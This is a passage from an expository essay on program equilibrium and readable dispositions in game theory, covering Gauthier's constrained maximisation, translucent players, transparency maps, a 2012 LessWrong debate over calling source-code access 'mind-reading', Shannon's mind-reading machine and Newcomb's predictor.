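The 2 is the gain from exploiting someone (5 − 1) divided by the gain from cooperating (3 − 1). The other term covers the risk of being exploited, which matters more when constrained maximisers are rare. The last two columns below use p = 0.8 and q = 0.2.

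| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed | Constrained maximiser's average | Straightforward maximiser's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 2.06 | 2.42 | 1.72 |

Recognition that is right four times in five is therefore good enough when many people are constrained maximisers, but not when fewer than a fifth are. However common constrained maximisers are, p must be more than twice q.

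*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) improves the calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation. If two constrained maximisers each recognise the other 90% of the time, independently, both cooperate in 81% of their meetings, but in 18% one cooperates while the other defects by mistake. Franssen then argues that the case for constrained maximisation may hold only for a single actor who joins a population of people who simply follow rules, and who can therefore treat r as given. If everyone chooses a disposition at the same time, r depends on their choices, and nobody in a population of straightforward maximisers has a reason to change.

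### Whether this is still the prisoner's dilemma

The economist Ken Binmore objects that readable dispositions change the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's choice doesn't affect the other player's, but if he can see her disposition and respond to it, her choice of disposition affects what he does. Gauthier's argument is then about a different game, and it can't show that cooperating is rational in the original one.

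Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, writes out the new game. With the payoffs used here, and perfect recognition, it looks like this:

| Disposition game | Player 2: constrained | Player 2: straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: constrained** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1: straightforward** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Two constrained maximisers are in equilibrium in this table, but no player can exploit another. Wärneryd asks why the table omits other dispositions, such as cooperating with everyone, or defecting against constrained maximisers and cooperating with straightforward ones. Gauthier's two dispositions don't specify how to treat players with these other dispositions, so they aren't complete strategies.

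The best reply to Binmore accepts that the game has changed. A program game is a different game from its base game, and nobody needs to claim that cooperation is an equilibrium of both. It can still be worth asking which game the players are in and whether they would gain by moving to another. Rasmusen, reviewing Binmore's *Playing Fair*, complains that Binmore refuses to ask this, even though in game theory new rules can help a player by lowering her own payoffs for actions she then won't take. In Rasmusen's example, if guilt reduced each player's payoff from exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 2.5, mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, would become an equilibrium.

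Binmore also doubts that people are readable. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), he calls the idea that they are the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" and remarks that newspapers are full of successful deceit. Wärneryd agrees that evolution is unlikely to produce honest signals of people's decision procedures. If every conditional cooperator had a green beard, a defector with a green beard would do better than any of them. This is a strong objection to Gauthier's account of people, but it applies to programs only when someone can display one text and run another.

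A further problem with intentions, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is why a player who sees another's intention should expect her to carry it out if she would benefit from ignoring it. This problem does not arise with programs because a player cannot reconsider after submitting one.

### When a change of plan might show

Translucency can also mean that a player's plans might leak while she is still deciding. The standard definition of a best response assumes that a player's beliefs about the others stay the same whichever of her own strategies she considers. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) drops this assumption and allows a player to believe that if she changed her strategy, the other player would change his too.

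*Translucent Players* (2016) describes a simple case in which a player thinks the other would detect a switch in her strategy with probability α and respond. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose she intends to cooperate and expects him to cooperate too, unless he notices her switching, in which case he would defect. The calculation is the same as for the impostor that displayed CliqueBot's text, so she gains nothing by switching if α is at least one half.

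A much smaller α can be enough if the temptation to defect is weak. If defecting alone pays 3.1 instead of 5, cooperating is better for any α above about 4.8%. A longer version of *Game Theory with Translucent Players* makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma in general terms. Strategies that ordinary rational players would rule out can become reasonable even if a player's beliefs about what would happen if she switched strategies differ only slightly from her actual beliefs.

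Halpern and Pass also work out which strategies remain possible if these beliefs are unrestricted. They assume that everyone is rational, that everyone believes the others would stay rational even if she switched strategies, and so on. A player then rules out a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other strategy. Repeating this step leaves exactly the strategies consistent with these assumptions. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating can earn 3 and defecting can earn as little as 1, so cooperation is not ruled out, although defecting earns more against either action by the other player.

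This differs from reading code, first because a player's belief that the other would notice her switch can be false. Two players who each overestimate the other's ability to detect a switch can both cooperate, although either could have defected unnoticed and collected 5. Second, the other player needs to detect only the switch, and may have no idea how she makes her decisions. Third, in a program game each program reads the other's finished code and already contains its response to a defector. A player who expects the right program therefore doesn't have to guess what the other player would do if he noticed a switch.

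### A single number

Programs can cooperate even if they learn only one number about each other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which each program sees a measure of how different the two programs are and uses it to choose the probability of each action. The main result is that, with a suitable measure, this can support the same cooperative outcomes as full source-code access.

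An exact measure of the difference between two programs is 0 if they are identical and positive otherwise. A program that cooperates when the measure is 0 and defects otherwise behaves like CliqueBot, without access to its opponent's text. The more interesting cases use an imprecise measure.

Suppose each program has a threshold and receives a reading, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. A program cooperates if its reading is no higher than its own threshold. Two programs with a threshold of 1 always cooperate with each other. If player 1 lowers her program's threshold by a small amount d, both readings rise by d. Player 2's program then defects with probability d, and player 1's with probability 2d.

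Whether she gains depends on the payoffs. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1, she gains 2d and loses 3d, so she doesn't change her threshold. With the usual payoff of 5 for defecting alone, a threshold of 0.75 earns her 3.125, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Cooperation is an equilibrium again if the measure counts the gap twice, because player 2's program then defects half the time and a threshold of 0.75 earns her only 2.625.

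Learning to cooperate in this way is harder than showing that an equilibrium exists. In experiments by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, neural networks that only learned best responses to each other didn't settle on cooperation. They did better when they first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against randomly generated opponents.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) models agents that, when considering a switch of strategy, treat it as evidence that similar agents will switch too. A number b measures how similar the agents are. At b = 0, the equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria in which everyone plays alike. At b = 1, the agents are exact copies and must play whichever common strategy is best for all of them. In one of the paper's games, full cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above 2/3.

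Suppose that in the usual prisoner's dilemma, b is the chance that when one player switches actions, the other makes the same switch. Mutual cooperation is then stable if b is at least one half, the same threshold as for α. But mutual defection stops being stable once b exceeds one third, because a player who switches to cooperation expects a payoff of 3b. In a program game, mutual defection always remains an equilibrium. In the similarity model, a player's switch to either action is evidence that the other player switches too, whereas a program that reads its opponent's code responds to a switch only if it is written to do so.

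### Beliefs in place of source code

A label can give a program even less information about its opponent than a similarity score. Wärneryd considers programs that see only which of two groups the opponent's program belongs to. There are four such programs, each written as two letters. For example, CD cooperates with group 1 and defects against group 2.

Let group 1 contain CC and CD, and group 2 contain DC and DD. A program's label then indicates whether it cooperates with members of group 1. If both players submit CD, both programs are in group 1 and cooperate. If one player switches to DC or DD, her program moves to group 2, the other program defects, and she gets 1 instead of 3. If she switches to CC, nothing changes. CD can therefore sustain cooperation even though it can't distinguish a copy of itself from a program that cooperates with everyone.

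Wärneryd proves that for any two-player game with finitely many actions, some grouping, usually with more than two groups, has an equilibrium with payoffs close to any that give each player more than the other could hold them to. These include payoffs that require correlated actions.

The transparency map of Duclaux and colleagues covers labels of this kind along with much else. There is a finite set of programs that the players may submit, and both players know the set. A transparency map assigns to each program a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the set, and the opponent's program receives that belief as input instead of the source code. In symbols, if player 2 submits p₂, player 1's action is

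a₁ = p₁(τ₁(p₂)),

where τ₁ is player 1's transparency map. If the map gives the same belief for every program, player 1's program learns nothing, and she is in effect choosing an action in the base game. If it assigns probability 1 to the program that player 2 really submitted, she has full source-code access.

A program also needs a rule for acting on its belief. Duclaux and colleagues take an ordinary program, ask which opponents it would cooperate with if it knew whom it faced, and add up their probabilities. The new program cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called caution. Suppose a version of DupocBot, the proof-searching program, believes that its opponent is a copy of itself with probability 0.6, CooperateBot with probability 0.25 and DefectBot with probability 0.15. It would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities add up to 0.85, so it cooperates if its caution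 is 0.8 and defects if it is 0.9. Unlike the original DupocBot, it can be wrong about its opponent and get a payoff of 0.

### Changes that the other program can't see

As with full access, every pure Nash equilibrium of the base game is still an equilibrium under any transparency map. The question is when anything else is. Duclaux and colleagues answer part of it with the idea of undetectable deviations. A player has them if, for every program she might submit, every belief it might receive and every action she might want, there is a replacement program that

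- gives her opponent's program the same belief as the original did, and
- takes the action she wants when it receives that belief.

In a pure program equilibrium, each player submits one definite program. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of these equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game.

1. Take a pure program equilibrium in which player 1's program does a and player 2's does b.
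2. Suppose some other action x would earn player 1 more against b.
3. She can replace her program with one that does x and gives player 2's program the same belief.
4. Player 2's program receives the same input as before, so it still does b.
5. Player 1 now earns more, which can't happen in an equilibrium. So a was already a best response to b, and the same argument applies to player 2.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. In Chicken, it leaves the two outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, but removes the one in which both swerve. Matching pennies has no pure program equilibrium under such a map.

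Regrouping Wärneryd's four programs shows how this can happen without reducing the number of labels. If CC and DD form group 1, and CD and DC form group 2, the label indicates whether a program treats both groups alike. Whichever group the opponent belongs to, each group contains one program that cooperates with it and one that defects. A player can therefore replace her program with one that has the same label but takes the opposite action against her opponent.

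| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Mutual cooperation in a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Label shows how a program treats group 1** | CC, CD | DC, DD | Yes |
| **Label shows whether it treats both groups alike** | CC, DD | CD, DC | No |

Both labels split four programs into two pairs. Only the one in the top row changes when a program stops cooperating with its opponent.

The restriction to pure equilibria matters because players can sometimes cooperate in a mixed one. With the second grouping, suppose each player submits DD with probability 12/19, DC with probability 5/19 and CD with probability 2/19. Each of these programs then averages 27/19, or about 1.42, and CC averages less, so this is an equilibrium. Two DC programs meet in about 7% of games, and they cooperate. A player who submits DC could switch unnoticed to CD, which defects against group 2 but cooperates with group 1. No program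 with the same label defects against both groups, and she doesn't know which group she will meet.

Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as an example of a setting where deviations can go undetected. A player runs the other's program on chosen inputs and sees the results, but not the code. Suppose player 2 tests player 1's program against a hundred opponents, and player 1 knows which ones. She can submit a program that cooperates with every cooperative opponent on the list and defects against anyone else. It passes the same tests as an honest program, but defects against player 2 in the real game if player 2's own program isn't on the list. More tests help only if they include the input the program will receive in the real game, or one it can't distinguish from that input. Someone with the source code could read the line that checks the list.

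Counting programs can also rule out undetectable deviations. A player can have them only if each belief is produced by at least as many programs as there are actions, since the player needs a replacement for each action. With eight programs and two actions, a map that produces more than four different beliefs therefore can't give a player undetectable deviations. Having four or fewer beliefs doesn't guarantee them, as the grouping that supports cooperation shows.

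### How much transparency cooperation needs

Between no access and full access, Duclaux and colleagues rely on computer experiments. They use a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. The players choose from eight programs. Four of them are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The others decide by running the opponent against simple programs:

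- **TitForTatBot** does whatever the opponent does to CooperateBot.
- **DBot** does the opposite of what the opponent does to DefectBot.
- **OBot** cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- **EBot** defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that tries to copy its opponent's move.

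With full access, in every equilibrium but one, either both players always cooperate or both always defect. In the exception, each player chooses at random among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, and both cooperate 11 times in 18. In every equilibrium where both always cooperate, each player submits DupocBot at least one time in nine.

To see which equilibrium a population might reach, the researchers used replicator dynamics, in which a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. All 1,000 random starting mixtures of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside DupocBot. CooperateBot depends on DupocBot to keep DefectBot from spreading. In a population that is two-thirds CooperateBot and one-third DupocBot, DefectBot averages exactly 2, the same as the other two programs, and it would spread if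 the share of CooperateBots were any higher.

The choice of programs makes some difference. When Duclaux and colleagues added one program that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot and another that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%.

They then replaced the source code with beliefs that gave more weight to programs resembling the real opponent. They measured the resemblance between two programs either by how many of the eight programs the two treat differently or by how many edits would turn one's code into the other's. The transparency level, from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the belief would remove. Eight equally likely programs amount to three bits of uncertainty, so a level of 0.48 means the signal would remove about 1.4 bits.

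The table gives the lowest level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium, in steps of 0.01.

| Caution | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a level of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

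At a caution of 1, DupocBot defects if it has any doubt, and these beliefs always give DefectBot some probability until the level reaches 1, so cooperation requires full access. Code-based beliefs require a lower level than beliefs based on the other measure at cautions up to 0.7, but a higher one at 0.8 and 0.9, so the amount of information alone doesn't determine whether programs can cooperate.

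The sharp thresholds also depend on the assumption that programs can't find short proofs that another program's search will fail. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations still reach full cooperation with full access. But at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear, and return at higher ones, and Duclaux and colleagues don't prove that more transparency always helps.

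The thresholds describe how much information these eight programs need, and cleverer programs might need less. In the beliefs based on behaviour, the real opponent is always the most likely candidate, because no other program resembles it perfectly. A program that assumed it faced the most likely candidate would therefore identify its opponent correctly at any level above 0. None of the eight does this, since they all add up probabilities and compare the total with their caution.

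The theorem about undetectable deviations doesn't depend on the choice of programs in this way, and it shows what full access contributes. Player 2's program can punish a defection only if defecting changes the input that program receives before it acts. Suppose a player can read every line of her opponent's program except the last, which can overrule all the others. She may also know the program's language and length, but no pure equilibrium can rest on punishing a change she can't see. The label that supports cooperation in Wärneryd's example reveals far less about the program, but it changes whenever a player tries to exploit a fellow cooperator.

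Seeing more than this can even hinder an agent, as when CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself because the copy has an extra space. Noticing a change also doesn't help an agent that isn't prepared to act on it, and in the trust game Alice isn't prepared to act when the robot's cooperation rate slips.

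## Whether reading the code counts as reading the mind

A transparency map can give a program anything from no information to its opponent's full source code. In 2012, commenters on *Formalizing Timeless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post that tries to turn timeless decision theory into a program, argued about the word "telepathic". They were thinking of programs that see the full source code.

In the prisoner's dilemma, that program considers four simple rules: always cooperate, always defect, match the opponent's move, and do the opposite of it. It uses the opponent's code to deduce how the opponent would treat an agent following each rule, and picks the rule with the highest payoff. Then it checks that the opponent would treat it just as well as an agent following that rule. If so, it makes the move that the rule prescribes. Two copies of the program both pick the matching rule and cooperate,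 so each has in effect offered a deal and accepted one without sending a message. The post's author warns that the proof is flawed as written, but later found a fix.

### The 2012 exchange

One participant wondered whether a theory that assumes players know this much about each other should be called "telepathic" instead of "timeless." Readers took the first version of the comment for mockery and voted it down until the site hid it. The participant, who had nothing against the word "telepathic," then reworded the comment following someone else's suggestion.

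The first objection was that "telepathic" implies supernatural communication. The objector agreed that the programs behave somewhat as if they were communicating, but said that they don't actually communicate. The proposer asked how a program could behave this way unless someone had communicated the opponent's code to it.

The proposer also found the word "timeless" odd, because the theory works in games that unfold over time, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The word also doesn't convey that a player needs the opponent's code. The proposer thought "mind-reading decision theory" might be even clearer, but it wouldn't keep the initials TDT.

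Another participant rejected the claim that no communication takes place. The code is useful to its reader only if it is accurate and ultimately determines what the agent does, so sharing it discloses more than players in game theory usually tell each other. Two AIs with each other's code could even run copies of each other and talk to the copies. But if their behaviour depended strongly on their circumstances, the participant added, they would also need copies of each other's current state.

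Someone replied with a case in which exchanging code would help but conversation wouldn't. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that the aims of agents who spread out across the universe will diverge, and that some may start using up shared resources. The others would see a distant defector too late to stop it, because its light would take so long to reach them. Agents who had exchanged code could still work out what the others would do.

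Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else*, a dialogue for general readers, has a simpler example. A pocket calculator on Earth and one on Mars both give 4 for 2 + 2, although no signal could travel between them in time. Someone on Earth who knows which sum the Martian calculator is computing knows its answer without receiving a signal from Mars.

Both sides were partly right about communication. The code has to reach its reader, but it can arrive years before the decision, and nothing needs to pass between the agents afterwards. People usually imagine a telepath, by contrast, as having a live connection to the other mind.

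The second objection came from a participant who understood "mind-reading" to include awareness of a system's current state. Two systems that know each other's strategies can't predict each other if the strategies use coin flips or depend on something only one of the systems can observe. The participant thought telepaths would also know the results of the flips and the observations.

The reply was that a telepath who decided a mixed strategy was best against an opponent would avoid learning the result of her coin flip until she acted, because she might leak it. Mind-reading in a competitive situation therefore wouldn't extend to "coin-reading". The person replying conceded that "mind-reading" was a bad phrase if most people understood it as the objector did, and asked for a good word for having access to an opponent's source code, preferably one beginning with T.

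The reply is sound advice for a player. O'Reilly's *Hack #48. Don't Overthink It* recommends the same thing to someone who hides a Go stone in each hand and has an opponent guess which is where. She should shake the stones in her cupped hands and take one in each at random, so that even she doesn't know the answer and her opponent can't get it by reading her mind.

The argument is weaker as a defence of the word "mind-reading". It shows that a careful player can keep a telepath from learning her coin flip, but not that a telepath is no better informed than a code-reader. Schelling's general, who tosses a coin to choose a beach, has to know the result days ahead so that he can send the boats. A telepath would learn the result from him, but someone who had only his decision procedure would not.

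The reply also applies only to competition. In the game of fight or relinquish, players do better by coordinating on a shared coin toss than by randomising independently, so two telepaths would want to read each other's coins. Programs that toss their own coins as they run can't learn the results from each other's code.

A third view in the discussion was that "telepathic" fits somewhat, because the programs need an unreasonable amount of knowledge about each other, though reading each other's thoughts would not be enough. The participant didn't explain why not, but CliqueBot suggests a reason. A telepath who watched CliqueBot prepare to defect against DefectBot would see the thought "defect" but wouldn't learn that CliqueBot cooperates with copies of itself, because that thought never occurs in this match.

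### Three uses of the word

People in this exchange agreed on nearly all the facts. They disagreed mostly because "mind-reading" has several established uses, and source-code access fits some better than others.

The oldest sense of mind-reading is telepathy, or direct access to what someone is thinking now. In the 1930s, the Duke University botanist Joseph Banks Rhine became notorious for studying extrasensory perception. Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) recounts that his early evidence came from exceptional individuals who seemed able to predict cards. Predicting a card from a well-shuffled pack requires knowing the result of the shuffle, and knowing exactly how the experimenter shuffles would not help. In the formula action = p(o, s, r), telepathy gives access to s, and to r once somebody knows it, but not to p.

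Psychologists and philosophers use "mind-reading" for an ability that people use every day, also called "theory of mind". David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the latter term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij define it in *Theory of mind in the Mod game* as the ability to reason about unobservable mental content, such as beliefs, goals and intentions. One account is that people do this by applying a theory, a set of generalisations about how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Another, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman defended, is that people do it by simulation, imagining themselves in the other person's position and seeing what they would decide.

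These two accounts resemble the two ways to predict a program's action from its code. Proving what the program will do is like applying a theory to it, and running it is a simulation. But a person who simulates a friend uses her own mind as the model, and makes mistakes where they differ. A program that runs its opponent's code uses the opponent's own procedure, so it can be wrong only about the inputs to that procedure.

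De Weerd and colleagues built agents that simulate others as people ordinarily do. In their game, several players each choose a number from 1 to 24, and a player scores a point for every other player whose number is one below hers, with 1 scoring against 24. The simplest agent, which has no theory of mind, tracks what the other players have been choosing, and if it expects 4, it plays 5. A first-order agent assumes that the others reason this way, so it expects 5 and plays 6. A second-order agent can go one step further and play 7.

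The researchers compared groups of these agents with people who had played the game for 100 rounds. The people's choices looked roughly random when pooled, but from round to round they tended to move up by a few numbers, much as groups of second-order and third-order agents did. The people could have the computer pick a number at random, but did so only 9% of the time.

The simplest agent in this experiment shows that prediction doesn't require attributing beliefs or goals to anyone. Biologists use "mind-reading" in this third, weaker sense. *Animal signals* (Krebs and Dawkins, 1984) applies the term to animals that respond to signs of what another animal is about to do. If a dog has to draw back its lips before it can bite, other dogs can learn to retreat when they see its teeth, even if they have no idea what anger is.

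An animal that relies on such signs can be manipulated, because a dog can bare its teeth without intending to bite. Krebs and Dawkins write that mind-reading gives the manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". The tournament programs that searched their opponents' code for a particular word were vulnerable in the same way. According to Noble's summary of their argument in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, manipulative signallers and sceptical receivers with conflicting interests drive each other towards signals that take more and more effort to produce. When their interests coincide, signals become quiet and take little effort.

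### Shannon's machine

The best-known machine with "mind-reading" in its name predicted its opponents' moves from their earlier ones. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described it in a 1953 memo called *A Mind-Reading (?) Machine*. It was built from relays at Bell Labs and played matching pennies against people. Shannon had simplified a machine by his colleague D. W. Hagelbarger. The abstract of Hagelbarger's paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, presents the original machine as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment, which the telephone industry might find useful.

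LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes the opening of the memo, where Shannon notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern had analysed the game mathematically and Edgar Allan Poe psychologically, and that the machine is closer to Poe's method. In Poe's story *The Purloined Letter*, a schoolboy wins a guessing game by copying his opponent's facial expression and waiting to see what thoughts come to him. The boy is simulating his opponent in Goldman's sense, which the machine does not do. But both methods are meant to exploit an opponent's habits, whereas von Neumann's strategy of flipping a fair coin does not depend on them.

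The machine sorts each moment of the game into one of eight situations, according to three facts:

- whether the player won or lost the round before last
- whether she then repeated her choice or switched
- whether she won or lost the last round

For each situation, it records whether she repeated or switched the last two times. If she did the same thing both times, it predicts that she will do it again. Otherwise it guesses at random.

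Suppose a player switches sides 80% of the time, whatever the situation. The machine's two memories are both "switch" 64% of the time, both "repeat" 4% of the time, and mixed the other 32%. It is therefore right

0.64 · 0.8 + 0.04 · 0.2 + 0.32 · 0.5 = 68%

of the time. If she switches 99% of the time, it is right in 98% of rounds. The language models in Foster's experiment that switched letters about this often would have been easy prey. Against someone who tosses a fair coin every round, the machine is right half the time, as Satat, in *Mind Reader*, a student project based on Shannon's design, points out. People find it extremely hard to produce such sequences unaided.

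A player who knows how the machine works can win 75% of the rounds. She has seen the same rounds as the machine, so she can keep track of its two memories for each situation. When they match, she does the opposite of what it predicts and is certain to win. The two memories then differ, so the next time that situation comes up, the machine guesses at random and she wins half the time. She repeats her latest behaviour on that occasion, which makes the memories match again. In each situation, she therefore alternates between a certain win and an even chance.

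If she knows the machine's rule (p) and its memories (s), she can win 75% of rounds. To win every round, she would also need to know its random guesses (r). The machine has no such knowledge of how its opponent thinks. It predicts her moves only from the record of her play, so it would make the same predictions about a second machine that left the same record.

### The argument for the label

Those who call source-code access mind-reading have an argument behind the word, though nobody in the 2012 exchange set it out in full. It goes roughly like this:

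1. An agent's decision is the output of its program.
2. The program's code fixes its output.
3. So whoever has the code has the decision.
4. Having someone's decision before she acts is reading her mind.

In a program game, the first premise is true because the players have agreed to let their programs act for them. The premise also fits timeless decision theory's view of a choice as the output of a computation, and *Towards a New Decision Theory* calls its algorithm's output the decision.

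Outside program games, the premise holds only if the code has the final say, as mentioned in the discussion. If a supervisor can veto a trading program's actions, the program's output is a recommendation. Someone who reads the code learns what the program will recommend, but the decision is in the supervisor's mind.

The second premise fails when a program's action depends on private state (s) or coin flips (r). Code fixes an output for each combination of inputs. The reader knows o, since it is her own code, but the program's code settles the action only if the program ignores s and r, as DefectBot does. The premise holds if "output" means the whole rule, including what the program does for each thermometer reading and each coin flip. But step 3 would then establish only that the reader knows the rule, and a player in matching pennies gains nothing from knowing that her opponent's rule is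 "toss a fair coin".

One could also take "code" to include the program's memories, sensor readings and random bits. This also makes the premise true, but no player in a standard program game has access to code in that sense. The argument sounds convincing because it is easy to read "output" as meaning the rule in step 2 but the action in step 3.

Even if the program has no private state and no random bits, so that its text settles what it will do, a reader may still not know what that is. The printed clues of a sudoku fix every number in the solution, but someone seeing them for the first time can't fill in the grid at a glance. Similarly, DupocBot has all of CupodBot's text but never determines that CupodBot will cooperate.

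Simulating an opponent can be slow as well as difficult, so a program may lag behind its opponent's thoughts, whereas a telepath would follow them live. In a thought experiment from Arbital, two programs simulate each other with a delay, so that after 15 seconds each knows what the other was thinking during the first 10. At that pace, if both have to answer after a minute, neither sees the other's last 20 seconds of thought, and either could change its mind in that time.

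Step 4 is more about the meaning of words than about games. Knowing what something will do isn't always reading a mind. For example, we can predict that a rock will stay on a gas pedal, but the rock has no mind to read. Code can also reveal much more than the decision. In the conversation with Filan, Oesterheld mentions a program that runs in circles ten times and then cooperates. It takes the same action as CooperateBot, but someone who reads its code also learns about the ten pointless circles. If a program has anything like a train of thought, a reader would find it in steps like these, and correctly predicting the output would not reveal it.

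The argument works as far as step 3 for programs that are deterministic, keep no private state and are simple enough for the reader to analyse in time. Many of the best-known programs in this literature, including CliqueBot, meet these conditions, which may be why the label seemed natural.

### Four readers

The three uses of "mind-reading" come apart when one applies them to particular cases.

| Who is reading what | Has access to the current state | Attributes beliefs or intentions | Can predict the action |
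|---|---|---|---|
| **A reader of fair_coin's code** | No | No | Only the odds |
| **A reader of seeded_coin's code** | Yes, by calculating it | No | Yes |
| **A reader of a huge neural network's numbers** | Yes, if she can run it | Not from the numbers alone | Yes, if she can run it |
| **A driver who reads faces** | Partly | Yes | Usually |

Someone who reads fair_coin's code can follow every step but can't predict its move. Reading the code therefore counts as mind-reading if that means understanding how an agent decides, but not if it means knowing what the agent will do.

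The 2012 objection about coin flips does not apply to seeded_coin, because its seed is printed in its code and anyone who has the code can compute the flips.

The neural network is the reverse of fair_coin. Suppose that it uses no random bits or private state, and that the reader has all of its billions of numbers and a computer fast enough to run it. She can predict its action perfectly and see every number it computes along the way, so like a telepath she has a full record of what is going on inside. But she may be unable to tell which of those numbers, if any, amount to a plan to defect. If her computer is too slow, she can't even predict the action, although she still has the entire text.

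The face-reading driver comes from a problem called Parfit's Hitchhiker, which Arbital retells. A traveller is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 when they get there. Both are entirely selfish, and nobody can enforce the promise. But the driver is very good at reading faces, and the traveller can't control hers, so if she knows she will refuse to pay, he will see it in her face.

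Once she is in the city, she loses nothing by refusing to pay, since she won't be sent back to the desert. A traveller who reasons this way knows in the desert that she will refuse, so the driver leaves her there. The driver does give a ride to a traveller who will pay.

Paying is the better disposition even if the driver reads the traveller correctly only a little more than half the time. Suppose she values her rescue at $1 million and the driver is right 51% of the time. If she is the kind of person who pays the $1,000, she averages 0.51 · $999,000, or $509,490. If she is the kind who refuses, she averages 0.49 · $1,000,000, or $490,000.

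The driver reads the traveller's mind in the ordinary human sense, by working out her intention from outward signs. He has no access to her decision procedure, but he sees part of her private state, namely what she now expects to do. A reader of her code, if she had any, could work out how she would act on the input "safe in the city", even if she had never thought about it. The driver would not foresee that a traveller who sincerely intends to pay will reconsider on arrival. The code-reader would foresee it, but might not know whether she was in the desert or at home.

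*Formalizing Timeless Decision Theory* gives a Cold War example of access like the driver's. The United States and the Soviet Union had spies in each other's governments, so each probably knew what the other was thinking, with some delay. The post speculates that this may have helped prevent nuclear war, and cites Schelling's idea of encouraging Soviet spies in certain departments so that Moscow wouldn't fear a first strike. But a commenter pointed out that a government that has quietly identified a spy can control what he reports, and the reports then stop being useful, as the dog's teeth do when someone arranges them.

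### Newcomb's predictor and the player's coin

Newcomb's predictor puts $1 million in the closed box only if it expects the player to leave the $1,000 in the open box. The thought experiment doesn't specify how it predicts her choice. If she decides by tossing a coin, whether it can predict her choice depends on what it knows.

Suppose she takes only the closed box with probability q, and both boxes otherwise. Consider three predictors, all of which know q.

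**It guesses the likelier choice.** It fills the closed box if q is above one half and leaves it empty otherwise. She averages

- $1,000,000 + (1 − q) · $1,000 if q is above one half
- (1 − q) · $1,000 if it is not

**It fills the box in proportion.** It puts q · $1,000,000 in the closed box. She always gets that amount, plus the $1,000 whenever she takes both, so she averages

q · $1,000,000 + (1 − q) · $1,000.

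**It sees the coin.** With probability q, her coin tells her to take only the closed box, the predictor has filled it, and she gets $1,000,000. With probability 1 − q, her coin tells her to take both, the closed box is empty, and she gets $1,000. She averages

q · $1,000,000 + (1 − q) · $1,000.

| Chance that she takes only the closed box | Guesses the likelier choice | Fills in proportion | Sees the coin |
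|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 25% | $750 | $250,750 | $250,750 |
| 50% | $500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 51% | $1,000,490 | $510,490 | $510,490 |
| 75% | $1,000,250 | $750,250 | $750,250 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

One participant in the 2012 discussion had always thought that taking one box with 51% probability would beat the predictor. If the predictor guesses the likelier choice, this strategy earns her $490 more on average than always taking one box. It earns her almost half a million dollars less with either of the other two predictors, and she then does best by always taking one box.

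The last two columns are identical even though their predictors know different things. The predictor that fills the box in proportion has only her probabilities, which a mixed-strategy simulation provides. The one that sees the coin has a pure-strategy simulation. Her payoff is the sum of the closed box's contents and any extra $1,000, so her average doesn't depend on how often the full box and the extra $1,000 coincide. In both cases, the closed box contains q · $1,000,000 on average, and she collects the extra $1,000 equally often.

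Whether the predictor sees her coin greatly affects her risk. At q = 50%, the proportional predictor leaves her with either $500,000 or $501,000, while the one that sees her coin leaves her with either $1,000,000 or $1,000. A player who dislikes gambling would much prefer the proportional predictor. In matching pennies, a predictor that sees her coin can win every time, while one that knows only that she plays each side with 50% probability can do no better than chance. So whether a mind-reader also needs to see the coin depends on the game.

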